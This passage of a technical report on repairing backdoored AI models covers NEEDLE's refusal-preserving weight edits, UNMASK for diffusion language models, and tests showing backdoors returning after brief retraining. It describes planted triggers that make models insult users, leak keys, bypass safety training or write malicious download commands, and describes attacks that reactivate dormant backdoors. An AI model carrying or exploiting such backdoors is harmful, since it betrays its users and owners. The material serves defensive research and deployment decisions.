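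Removing b alone would make the model less safe, because b overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. The defender finds those directions by comparing 100 answers in which the model refused a harmful request with 100 in which it complied. The average difference gives the main refusal direction, and the variation between the pairs gives three more. These four directions are the columns of a matrix R.

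The edit replaces each weight matrix W that writes to the layer's output with

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|², where u = b − RRᵀb

Here bᵀW measures how strongly the matrix pushes activations in the backdoor direction, and u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions, which are the columns of R. The formula subtracts only along u, so RᵀW′ equals RᵀW and the push towards refusal stays the same. Because bᵀu equals |u|², the subtraction also makes bᵀW′ zero, which removes the push towards b.

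A two-dimensional example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0), the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8), and a column of W is (1, 2). The column's component along b is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 × b would leave (−0.32, 0.24), which removes the backdoor component but changes the refusal component from 1 to −0.32. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of u = (0, 0.8), which leaves (1, −0.75). This also removes the backdoor component, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, but keeps the refusal component at 1.

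NEEDLE makes this edit at layers 12 to 34, one after another. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so the refusal signal can still drift. After each edit, NEEDLE runs the model again and makes a small correction to bring the signal back.

Kim and colleagues checked that the four refusal directions affect behaviour. A backdoored Gemma model refused about 95% of 128 harmful requests. When they removed the main refusal direction from its activations at one layer, the refusal rate fell to 48%. Removing all four lowered it to 18%, while removing random directions of the same size left it between 56% and 81%.

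The backdoor direction also seems specific to each attack. In the insult backdoors, it makes the words "stupid" and "idiots" more likely, and in the secret-key backdoors, "KEY" and "SECRET".

Where the defender measures the direction also matters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and found that internal features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the response. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma. Removing the direction measured at the last token of the prompt left the ASR at 100%, but the same simple removal reduced it to 5.5% when they measured the direction across the whole answer.

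### NEEDLE compared with four other repairs

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with retraining on triggered prompts and with three repairs that don't use the trigger: fine-tuning on clean examples; CROW, which smooths the changes between layers; and BD-VAX, which learns from synthetic backdoors. The table shows averages over the six backdoors. Capability is the relative change in the average score on five benchmarks. The next column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of 749 harmful requests that drew a harmful response. The KL divergence is for clean prompts.

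| Model | Repair | ASR | Capability | Harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 99.50% | | | |
| | NEEDLE | 1.67% | −0.48% | +4.0 | 0.03 |
| | Retraining on triggered prompts | 29.42% | +0.70% | +6.0 | 0.50 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | +0.77% | +1.4 | 0.54 |
| | CROW | 5.00% | −14.80% | +19.8 | 0.64 |
| | BD-VAX | 37.58% | +1.64% | +6.5 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 99.08% | | | |
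| | NEEDLE | 5.00% | −0.72% | −3.7 | 0.11 |
| | Retraining on triggered prompts | 29.58% | +1.90% | +3.4 | 0.55 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | +2.00% | −2.4 | 0.57 |
| | CROW | 63.25% | −4.49% | +3.6 | 0.38 |
| | BD-VAX | 27.75% | +3.89% | +1.4 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate on both models and changed their ordinary predictions least. CROW was the only other repair with a similar rate, and only on Gemma, which it seriously damaged. Clean fine-tuning kept the models' abilities but left most of the backdoors working.

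The damage from CROW was concentrated in a few skills. The next table gives Gemma's scores, averaged over the six backdoored models.

| Benchmark | Before repair | After NEEDLE | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| Science (ARC) | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71% | 71% | 43% |

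After CROW, Gemma kept its scores on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, but its scores fell on the two that require a written answer. An owner who tested only general knowledge would have thought CROW almost harmless.

NEEDLE causes small losses on average, but some models lost more. One Qwen model's score for following instructions fell by 4.4 points, and two models lost about 3.5 points in mathematics. The average fall in harmful responses on Qwen comes mainly from one model with an insult backdoor, whose rate dropped from 57% to 28%. Across the other Qwen models, the rate rose by about 1.2 points on average.

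Fine-tuning can also repair damage that NEEDLE does not fix. One Qwen model with an insult backdoor scored 49.3% on the science benchmark before repair, 48.8% after NEEDLE and 58.8% after BD-VAX, which includes further training on clean examples. The poisoned training had probably lowered the score. One Gemma model with an insult backdoor gave harmful responses to 64% of harmful requests before repair, 67% after NEEDLE and 42% after clean fine-tuning. The owner of such a model might do best to remove the backdoor with NEEDLE and then fine-tune, but Kim and colleagues leave the effect of later fine-tuning to future work.

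The comparison favours NEEDLE on the secret-key backdoors, because the researchers used coding prompts to find the backdoor direction but gave the competing repairs general instruction examples. NEEDLE reduced the attack success rate of these backdoors to zero on both models. The best competing results on Qwen, both from BD-VAX, were 74% with one trigger and 33% with the other. The other repairs might have come closer to zero with coding examples.

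As with exact matching, a low ASR here doesn't show that the repaired model answers triggered prompts well. For insults and refusals, the test only checks for keywords such as "stupid" and "sorry". The benchmarks don't measure the quality of these answers either, because their questions contain no trigger.

### Trading safety against ability

Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE with parts changed or left out, using one Gemma model with an insult backdoor triggered by "BadMagic".

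| Version of NEEDLE | ASR | Capability lost | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, layers 12–34 | 3.0% | 0.21% | 5.8 points |
| No protection for refusal | 5.5% | 0.26% | 14.0 points |
| Protects one refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.67% | 11.6 points |
| Edits layers 1–22 | 0.0% | 3.45% | 2.5 points |
| Edits all layers, 1–34 | 0.0% | 4.05% | 2.1 points |

When the repair did not protect refusal, the model gave harmful responses to about 60 more of the 749 requests than after the full method. Capability hardly changed, so the benchmarks would not have detected this. Protecting only the main refusal direction helped a little, but protecting all four directions helped much more.

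Editing the early layers removed the backdoor completely and left the model safer than the standard version did. But it reduced the model's capability by 3.5% to 4% and quadrupled the KL divergence. Kim and colleagues chose to edit only the middle and later layers. An owner whose model could cause serious harm might choose to edit the early layers too, although the difference between an attack success rate of 3% and zero is only six of the 200 test prompts.

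### Why planted refusals are hardest to remove

NEEDLE works least well when the planted behaviour is itself a refusal, because it has to remove one kind of refusal and preserve another. The table shows how closely each kind of backdoor direction matches the refusal directions, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). Where a cell has two figures or ranges, Gemma's comes first.

| Planted behaviour | Overlap with main refusal direction | Overlap with all four | ASR after NEEDLE |
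|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key in code | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.17 | 0% on both |
| Insult | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.59 | 0.5–3%, 1–2% |
| Fixed refusal | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0–6.5%, 11.5–15.5% |

As the overlap grows, u gets shorter and the edit has to be larger. With an overlap of 0.86, u has a length of about 0.51, so cancelling the same push takes an edit about twice as large as with no overlap. If the backdoor direction lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and the formula would not work.

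The direction is also harder to find for a planted refusal. Only the triggered answers are refusals, so comparing them with ordinary answers mostly measures refusal in general. Kim and colleagues therefore generate one ordinary answer and run that same text through the model after the prompt with and without the trigger. Any difference in the activations must then come from the trigger, but the remaining signal is at least a hundred times weaker than for an insult backdoor.

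Other repairs usually did worse than NEEDLE. After clean fine-tuning, the planted refusals still had an ASR of 92% to 100%. Retraining on triggered prompts lowered the ASR further than NEEDLE did, to 0.5% in all four cases, but it raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. Retraining teaches the model to answer helpfully where it used to refuse, and this seems to carry over in part to requests it should refuse. A defender could try adding triggered harmful requests with proper refusals to the training examples, though the comparison didn't test this.

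### How far the results apply

Kim and colleagues' paper is a preprint under peer review, and it tests their own method, NEEDLE. Most of their models have 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models. In an additional test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, NEEDLE cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.5% with no rise in harmful responses. In two more tests, on smaller models whose backdoors came from fine-tuning all the weights instead of an adapter, the rate fell to 5% and 2%. All three additional tests used the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger.

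Every backdoor in the comparison had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, which suits a method that finds a single direction. An attacker could design a backdoor that spreads over many directions or has a trigger that depends on meaning. Kim and colleagues also gave NEEDLE the exact trigger, while Microsoft's scanner sometimes recovers only a fragment or a substitute. A substitute that reliably produces the same behaviour might lead to nearly the same direction, because NEEDLE measures activations across the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest combining NEEDLE with trigger detection but haven't tested the two together.

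### Repairing masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, which makes it easier to find the trigger in a suspicious prompt. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* presents a method called UNMASK, which blanks out each token of the prompt in turn and measures two things. One is the token's influence, or how much the model's first predictions for the answer change without it. The other is how poorly the token fits its surroundings. The two combine as

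suspicion = influence × m/(m + c)

where c is the probability the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. An ordinary word might have an m of 0.01 and a c of 0.19, which multiplies its influence by 0.05. A trigger that fits its surroundings badly might have an m of 0.001 and a c of 0.0001, which multiplies its influence by 0.91.

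UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts when set to flag 5% of clean ones, and it identified the trigger token over 99% of the time. It needs a triggered prompt to do this, so the defender cannot learn the trigger until an attacker uses it.

The repair is almost the same as the one for image generators with a known text trigger. The defender freezes one copy of the backdoored model and trains another to match the frozen copy's predictions on the clean prompt, whether or not the trained copy's prompt contains the trigger. The training takes 600 steps on 512 clean prompts and requires neither correct answers nor a clean model.

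The researchers repaired 40 backdoored models. Eight came from an attack called BadDLM and 32 from one called ShadowMask, which planted eight backdoors in each of four models. Another AI model scored the quality of answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5.

| Attack and planted behaviour | Model | ASR | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDLM, malicious code | LLaDA-8B | 100% → 0% | 2.84 → 2.76 |
| | Dream-7B | 97% → 0% | 3.44 → 3.49 |
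| BadDLM, bypassing safety training | LLaDA-8B | 89% → 5% | 3.88 → 4.14 |
| | Dream-7B | 87% → 4% | 3.46 → 3.39 |
| BadDLM, changed attribute | LLaDA-8B | 88% → 0% | 3.98 → 3.90 |
| | Dream-7B | 99% → 0% | 3.65 → 3.65 |
| BadDLM, inserted content | LLaDA-8B | 96% → 0% | 3.37 → 3.40 |
| | Dream-7B | 92% → 1% | 3.76 → 3.38 |
| ShadowMask, average of eight | LLaDA-8B | 99% → 0% | 4.20 → 4.25 |
| | MMaDA-8B | 96% → 0% | 2.36 → 2.46 |
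| | Dream-7B | 99% → 0% | 3.87 → 3.93 |
| | LLaDA2.0-mini | 99% → 0% | 4.05 → 3.93 |
| Average of the 12 rows | | 95% → 1% | 3.57 → 3.56 |

Average quality hardly changed because gains on some models, including 0.26 points on one LLaDA-8B model, offset losses on others. The largest loss was 0.38 points on one Dream-7B model, about a tenth of its score, and the next largest was 0.12 points, on LLaDA2.0-mini. The backdoors that bypassed safety training were the hardest to remove completely.

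The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoor to have little influence on the model's first predictions. In the one case they tried, this weakened the backdoor itself, reducing its attack success rate from 82% to 6%.

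## Testing whether the repair holds and deciding whether to deploy

If the repaired model still does its ordinary work well, the owner has to check whether the backdoor is gone. The owner can run four tests, ideally starting with the cheapest: try the original trigger, try variants of it, search the repaired model for a new trigger, and briefly retrain a copy to see whether the backdoor returns. If the model fails a test, it needs another repair before the remaining tests are worth running. Passing all four doesn't rule out a backdoor, so the owner also has to decide how much risk to accept.

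### The original trigger and its variants

An owner who knows the trigger should try it on many inputs that were not used in the repair. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, did this with backdoored adapters for language models. Their trigger, a code comment at the end of a request, made the model write a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. For each part of the adapter, their repair removes the direction in which the trigger most shifts that part's output. They tested a repaired model with 500 million parameters on 50 new requests, each with 20 different endings. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 70.3% to zero.

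With no successes in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from zero to 0.38%. But these trials weren't independent, because each request appeared 20 times. If a request that fails with one ending tends to fail with the others, the test is closer to 50 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Adding requests would narrow the range more than adding endings.

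The variants matter because some backdoors respond to much more than the exact trigger. Before the repair, the exact trigger worked on all 12 prompts that Fu and Gao first tried on this small model, and the 20 endings worked 60.4% of the time on average. On models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the exact trigger still always worked, but the 20 endings worked only 5.4% and 12.9% of the time. A variant that never worked on the backdoored model can't show that a repair succeeded, so the tester should try each one on the saved copy first.

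The tester should also use the version of the model that will be deployed. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the 20 endings worked 6.7% of the time at full precision and 34.2% when the weights were compressed to 4-bit form.

### Searching again for a trigger

Running trigger inversion again after the repair can reveal patterns that the owner hasn't thought of. An and colleagues found another pattern that activated the backdoor when they searched an image generator again after a brief repair. If the repair trained the model against patterns from one kind of search, a different kind is more likely to find what the first one missed. The owner should also run the same search on a comparable clean model, if there is one, because ordinary weaknesses can look like triggers.

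A search that finds no backdoor is weaker evidence that the model is clean after a repair than before it. A partly removed backdoor works less often, which may make it harder to detect. Reese and colleagues tested TrojAI's detectors on models whose backdoors had only partly worked from the start. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

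For models that answer questions about a text, the weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. For large language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1 on strong backdoors, but on 12 models with weaker ones, the scores varied widely and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and nobody had repaired them, but a repaired model with some of its backdoor left could be similarly hard to detect.

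### Retraining a copy to see whether the backdoor returns

The last test checks whether the repair removed what the model had learned about the trigger or only stopped it from affecting the output. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024, not the group that developed CROW) made this test well known in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored image classifiers with several leading methods, most of which brought the ASR close to zero. Then they retrained each model for five passes over 1,000 images. Most of these images were clean. The few that had the trigger and the attacker's label numbered less than 1% of the poisoned images that had created the backdoor.

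The backdoors came back quickly. The attack success rate (ASR) recovered by about 82 percentage points on average in models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), and by about 85 points in those repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method. Min and colleagues called the safety of such models "superficial".

Two comparisons support this reading. The researchers gave the same retraining to models that had never had a backdoor, and their ASR stayed low, so the few poisoned images weren't enough to teach the trigger from scratch. ASR also stayed low in models that the researchers had repaired by training them on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger. A durable repair is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

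To find out why the other repairs didn't last, the researchers mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights

This check mixes the weights of the repaired and backdoored models in different proportions and measures the attack success rate (ASR) of each mixture. For most repairs, the ASR had already passed 20% by the time the mixture was about half backdoored model. For the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed at about 2% or less until more than 80% of the weights came from the backdoored model. Most repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger failed, when a little more training could still make it work again. An owner who knows the trigger and has kept the backdoored model can run this check without any training.

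Min and colleagues used the finding to design a more durable repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which starts from a reconstructed trigger. At each step, PAM moves a short way back towards the backdoored model, computes the weight change that would correct the errors there, and applies that change to the repaired model. The table compares PAM with the repair that used the real trigger. The clean accuracy figures are from before the retraining.

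| Dataset | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy, real trigger | ASR after retraining, real trigger | Clean accuracy, PAM | ASR after retraining, PAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 93.5% | 2.2% | 92.7% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 76.8% | 0.5% | 75.6% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.9% | 68.2% | 7.5% |

PAM's durability came with a loss of about two points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. The repair that used the real trigger was more durable on average and lost less accuracy.

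### Follow-up tests in 2026

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the retraining test with ten kinds of backdoor, including some that are hard to separate from the model's ordinary knowledge. It also introduced a new repair, BI-BAU, which searches for a small change to each clean image that has the same effect as a trigger but leaves the content recognisable, then trains the model to label the changed image correctly. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for clean images. The table shows averages for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

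| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger) | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP (another pruning method) | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

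The ASR right after a repair poorly predicted how long the repair would last. Among the methods that work without the real trigger, SAU had the second-lowest ASR right after repair but the highest after retraining.

PAM did much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Harder backdoors explain part of the gap, but the two papers' results also differ for the simple BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. After retraining, the patch still worked on 3.9% of images in Min and colleagues' experiment and 58.1% in Zhu and colleagues'. Outside researchers haven't yet tested BI-BAU in the same way. It lowered clean accuracy by six points on these classifiers and by eight on a vision transformer. Refool, a backdoor whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, returned to 71% even after the researchers had trained the model against the actual trigger. Zhu and colleagues describe genuine removal as an unresolved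 problem.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar test on a model that handles both pictures and text. After older pruning repairs, 50 poisoned examples brought the ASR back to a high level. It rose much more slowly after the paper's own repair, OrthoPurify. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so we can't tell how much of the rise was new learning.

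Fu and Gao did include such a model. They merged each repaired adapter into its base model, attached a new adapter, and trained it on just five poisoned examples. Each ASR in the table comes from 12 prompts, so a different result on one prompt would change it by about eight percentage points.

| Starting model | ASR before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by removing one direction | 0% | 100% | 100% |
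| Repaired with a version of NEEDLE | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Repaired by removing six directions from both of the adapter's matrices | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Base model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Base model with an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The repair that had scored zero out of 1,000 failed completely after one pass of retraining. But by the second pass, the base model, which had never been poisoned, had learned the backdoor too. A tester who ran only the two-pass version would have concluded that every repair had failed. The retraining has to be short enough that a clean model doesn't learn the backdoor, and the tester can check this only by retraining a clean model the same way.

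The NEEDLE result is weak evidence about Kim and colleagues' original method, which edits full weight matrices and protects refusal. Fu and Gao's version edits one of the adapter's two small matrices and protects the main direction of its ordinary output. In such a small space, that direction overlaps heavily with the backdoor's, so protecting it leaves about half of the backdoor's main direction in place. Nobody has reported how well the original NEEDLE's repair holds up after retraining.

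For these adapters too, a durable repair meant losing some performance. Fu and Gao removed the trigger's effect in stages. With 58% of it left, the backdoor returned fully in one pass. With 28% left it returned to 75%, and with 12% left it didn't return at all. By then the repair had removed about two-thirds of the adapter. The model's perplexity on ordinary text had risen from 23.6 after the first stage to 24.1, compared with 24.6 when the adapter was deleted altogether. The durable repair had therefore removed about half of the advantage the adapter still gave after the first stage.

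### What an attacker could do with a dormant backdoor

An attacker who can retrain a model could also plant a new backdoor in a clean one, so a backdoor that returns after retraining isn't always a practical threat. It matters most to an owner who will keep fine-tuning the model on unchecked data or who will publish the weights. Even fine-tuning on clean images can bring the backdoor back, as it did in one of Lin and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers.

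Min and colleagues also showed that an attacker may not need to change the weights. They trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, so that the repaired model would respond as its retrained copy did. This raised the ASR by an average of 66 points across five repairs. The pattern had little effect on images without the trigger, or on models that had never had a backdoor. The pattern was less effective when designed for a different repair than the one used, with an average ASR of 32%.

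The researchers' first altered triggers also fooled clean models, which suggested that they exploited ordinary weaknesses. The researchers had to add a penalty to rule this out. An owner who runs this test should check the altered triggers on a clean model for the same reason.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports the same attack on models repaired with a newer pruning method. The attacker could query the repaired model without limit and see its output probabilities. The ASR stayed below 50% in only half the cases. An owner can make this attack harder by limiting queries and returning only the final answer. The attack belongs at the end of testing because it starts from the retrained copy.

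### TrojAI's verdict and the near-zero results

According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor without damaging the model was still an unsolved problem as of January 2026, and there was no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean. They wrote that a method with provable guarantees would be a major advance, and they advised organisations to assess the risks before deploying any AI model in a critical system.

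Yet many papers report that repair removes almost all of the backdoor. Yang and colleagues' repair left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, and *BackFlush* reports about 1% on language models. Reese and colleagues themselves describe two of TrojAI's repair methods as promising. One of them, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on randomly labelled data until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its ordinary task, then retrains it on that task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

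The papers' results are compatible with TrojAI's verdict. The papers measure how often a particular trigger works on a particular model after repair, while TrojAI's verdict is about whether a defender can know that no trigger works. A thousand failed attempts with one trigger are good evidence about that trigger but little evidence about others.

A repair that works against one backdoor can also fail against another. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, I-BAU lowered the ASR of a BadNets patch to 1.5% but left that of Narcissus, a clean-label attack, at 99.7%. A paper that tested only the BadNets patch could truthfully report near-complete removal. Results can differ between models too. Fu and Gao's one-direction repair lowered the ASR to zero in six of their seven model configurations, but only from 17.5% to 16.2% in the seventh, a 4-billion-parameter model called Spark-X2.6.

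Most published tests are also easier than real cases. Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely test defences against clean-label attacks and almost never against an attacker who knows about the defence. Only about a fifth of the papers they reviewed used the full ImageNet dataset. When they ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, defences did substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks. Some attackers also design backdoors to survive removal, so a good average result is even less of a guarantee that a particular repair has worked.

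Researchers also usually have better reference data than an owner does. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading repairs with different kinds of clean data. The repairs needed high-quality data from the same distribution as the training set, and worked much less well with data from elsewhere.

Teams in TrojAI's language-model competition had few of these advantages, and the entry with the best overall score left the backdoors working about two-thirds of the time. That result is probably a better guide for an owner who has downloaded a suspicious model, and the near-zero results for one who has good data and knows the trigger.

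### The decision rule

Since no test can prove that a model is clean, the owner has to compare the value of the repaired model with the risk that remains. Repair is the better choice when

uV − C − qL > F

Here V is the value of the model before repair, and u is the share of its utility that the repair keeps. C is the cost of the repair, including the tests. L is the loss if a remaining backdoor causes harm, and q is the chance that a working backdoor remains and causes that loss. F is the value of the fallback minus its own costs and risks. If the only alternative is to have no model, F is zero.

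In an invented example, a model is worth $10 million, and a repair costing $0.2 million keeps 97% of its utility. The owner could use an older model worth $6 million instead. A successful attack on the repaired model would cost L = $100 million. Before counting that risk, the repaired model is worth $9.7 million − $0.2 million = $9.5 million, which is $3.5 million more than the older one. Deploying it is the better choice only if the expected loss, qL, is less than $3.5 million, so the probability of a successful attack, q, must be below 3.5%. Without an older model to use, the owner could accept a q of up to 9.5%.

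The size of the possible loss can reverse the decision. If q is 2% and the loss is 100, the repaired model is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, and the owner should use it. If the loss is 200, it is worth only 5.5, so the older model is better. The table shows the highest q that the owner could accept at different losses.

| Loss if the backdoor causes harm ($ million) | Highest acceptable q with a fallback worth 6 | Highest acceptable q with no fallback |
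|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 0.95% |

The rule also helps with choosing between repairs. In the example, losing another percentage point of utility costs $100,000, the same as raising q by 0.1 points. BI-BAU left Zhu and colleagues' classifiers about two points less accurate than ANP did. If accuracy is a fair measure of value, BI-BAU would be the better choice if its q were more than about 0.2 points lower than ANP's. When L is large compared with V, a more thorough repair is usually worth some loss of utility.

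Under the rule, a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. An owner who couldn't survive the larger loss, or whose model could injure people, should set a stricter limit.

### Why q is the hardest number to estimate

An owner can measure u by comparing test results from before and after the repair, and calculate C from the bills. V, L and F are business estimates, often rough, but organisations make similar ones for other decisions. There is much less evidence about q, which depends on whether a working backdoor remains and whether anyone will use it to cause the loss.

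q can be higher or lower than the measured ASR. If a trigger works on 1% of inputs, an attacker who can try 100 different inputs has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. Reese and colleagues point out that a backdoor with a low success rate may still be useful to an attacker when the model receives the trigger many times or has many users. But if nobody who knows the trigger can reach the model, q may be close to zero even with a high ASR.

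Published experiments can't settle the first part of q either. To be 95% confident that a repair fails on less than 3.5% of backdoored models, a researcher would need to repair about 85 comparable models without a failure. Zhu and colleagues tested ten backdoors per method, more than many papers do, but even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. These figures also apply only if the owner's backdoor resembles the ones in the experiments, and an owner who hasn't found the trigger can't check that.

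There is no record of real attacks to show how often someone uses a surviving backdoor. It is therefore more useful to work out the highest acceptable q first, and then ask whether the evidence makes a lower value believable. If the limit is 35%, it may be easy to defend the claim that a model that has passed all four tests falls below it. No current test comes close to supporting that claim for a limit of 0.35%, so an owner whose potential loss makes the limit that low, and who has a decent fallback, should use the fallback.

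### Setting a stopping point in advance

The owner should decide what counts as success before starting the repair. Otherwise, the owner may accept whatever the last attempt produced, or keep adjusting the settings until the model passes by luck. The two main limits are a minimum utility and a maximum attack success rate (ASR), and both depend on what the model is for.

In the example, with q at 2%, the decision rule favors the repaired model over the fallback only if u is above (6 + 0.2 + 2)/10, or 82%. That is the lowest possible floor for u, and most owners will need a higher one. They will also need separate floors for abilities that the model must keep, because an average can hide the kind of loss in a single class that Song and colleagues found. For a language model, the share of harmful requests that it refuses needs its own floor.

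The ceiling should apply to the top of the confidence interval, not to the measured rate. Meeting a ceiling of 1%, for example, requires testing at least 300 independent triggered inputs with no successes. The retraining test needs a separate ceiling, based on how a clean model performs after the same retraining.

A defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR, but can still use the accuracy floor to choose how strong the repair should be. Min and colleagues did this with PAM, where moving further back towards the backdoored model at each step made the repair more durable but slightly lowered clean accuracy. They chose a step size that kept accuracy on a validation set above a fixed floor, such as 92%. This makes the repair as strong as the floor allows, but doesn't show that the repair is strong enough.

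Sometimes no repair meets both limits. Suppose the owner of one of Zhu and colleagues' classifiers wanted a clean accuracy of at least 85% and an ASR of no more than 20% after retraining. Going by the averages, ANP and BTI-DBF would be accurate enough, but their ASR would be far above 20%. BI-BAU would meet the ASR limit but fall just short on accuracy, at 84.2%. Only fine-tuning with the real trigger would meet both limits.

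It makes more sense for an owner in this position to look for something that would make the repair easier, above all the trigger itself or better reference data, and try again with fresh test inputs than to simply lower the floor to 84%. The owner should also cap the number of attempts, because each one adds to C and makes it more likely that a repair will score well by chance. If the last attempt still misses a limit, the owner should use the fallback or find a safer way to use the model.

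### Restricting use or adding a filter

Restricting the model's use can lower both q and L. A company might let only its own staff use the model, keep it away from outside documents that could contain a trigger, or require a person's approval before it acts. A filter lowers q by blocking some triggered inputs. The table continues the invented example but assumes a q of 5%, which is too high for unrestricted use. The filter costs 0.3 and stops 60% of attacks. Limiting the model to internal use lowers its value from 10 to 8 and the possible loss from 100 to 20.

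| Option | Calculation ($ million) | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired model, unrestricted | 9.7 − 0.2 − 5 | 4.5 |
| Repaired model with a filter | 9.7 − 0.5 − 2 | 7.2 |
| Repaired model, internal use only | 7.76 − 0.2 − 1 | 6.6 |
| Fallback | | 6.0 |

Either measure makes the repaired model better than the fallback. The filter's benefit is less certain, because it depends on the 60% holding for backdoors that survive the repair. The filter may miss the same faint or unusual triggers that the repair missed. For this reason, Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where a model came from, filtering while it runs, and continued monitoring for odd behaviour.

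An owner who knows what the backdoor does can also check the model's outputs for it. Fu and Gao's backdoor produced a malicious command, so they added a filter that analyses the structure of any code the model writes. It caught the command in all six types of disguise they tried. Such a filter doesn't need to recognise the trigger, so it still works if the attacker changes the trigger. It suits backdoors with a recognisable result, such as a dangerous command or a leaked key. It can't detect a backdoor that makes a classifier mistake one road sign for another, because the wrong label looks like any other answer.
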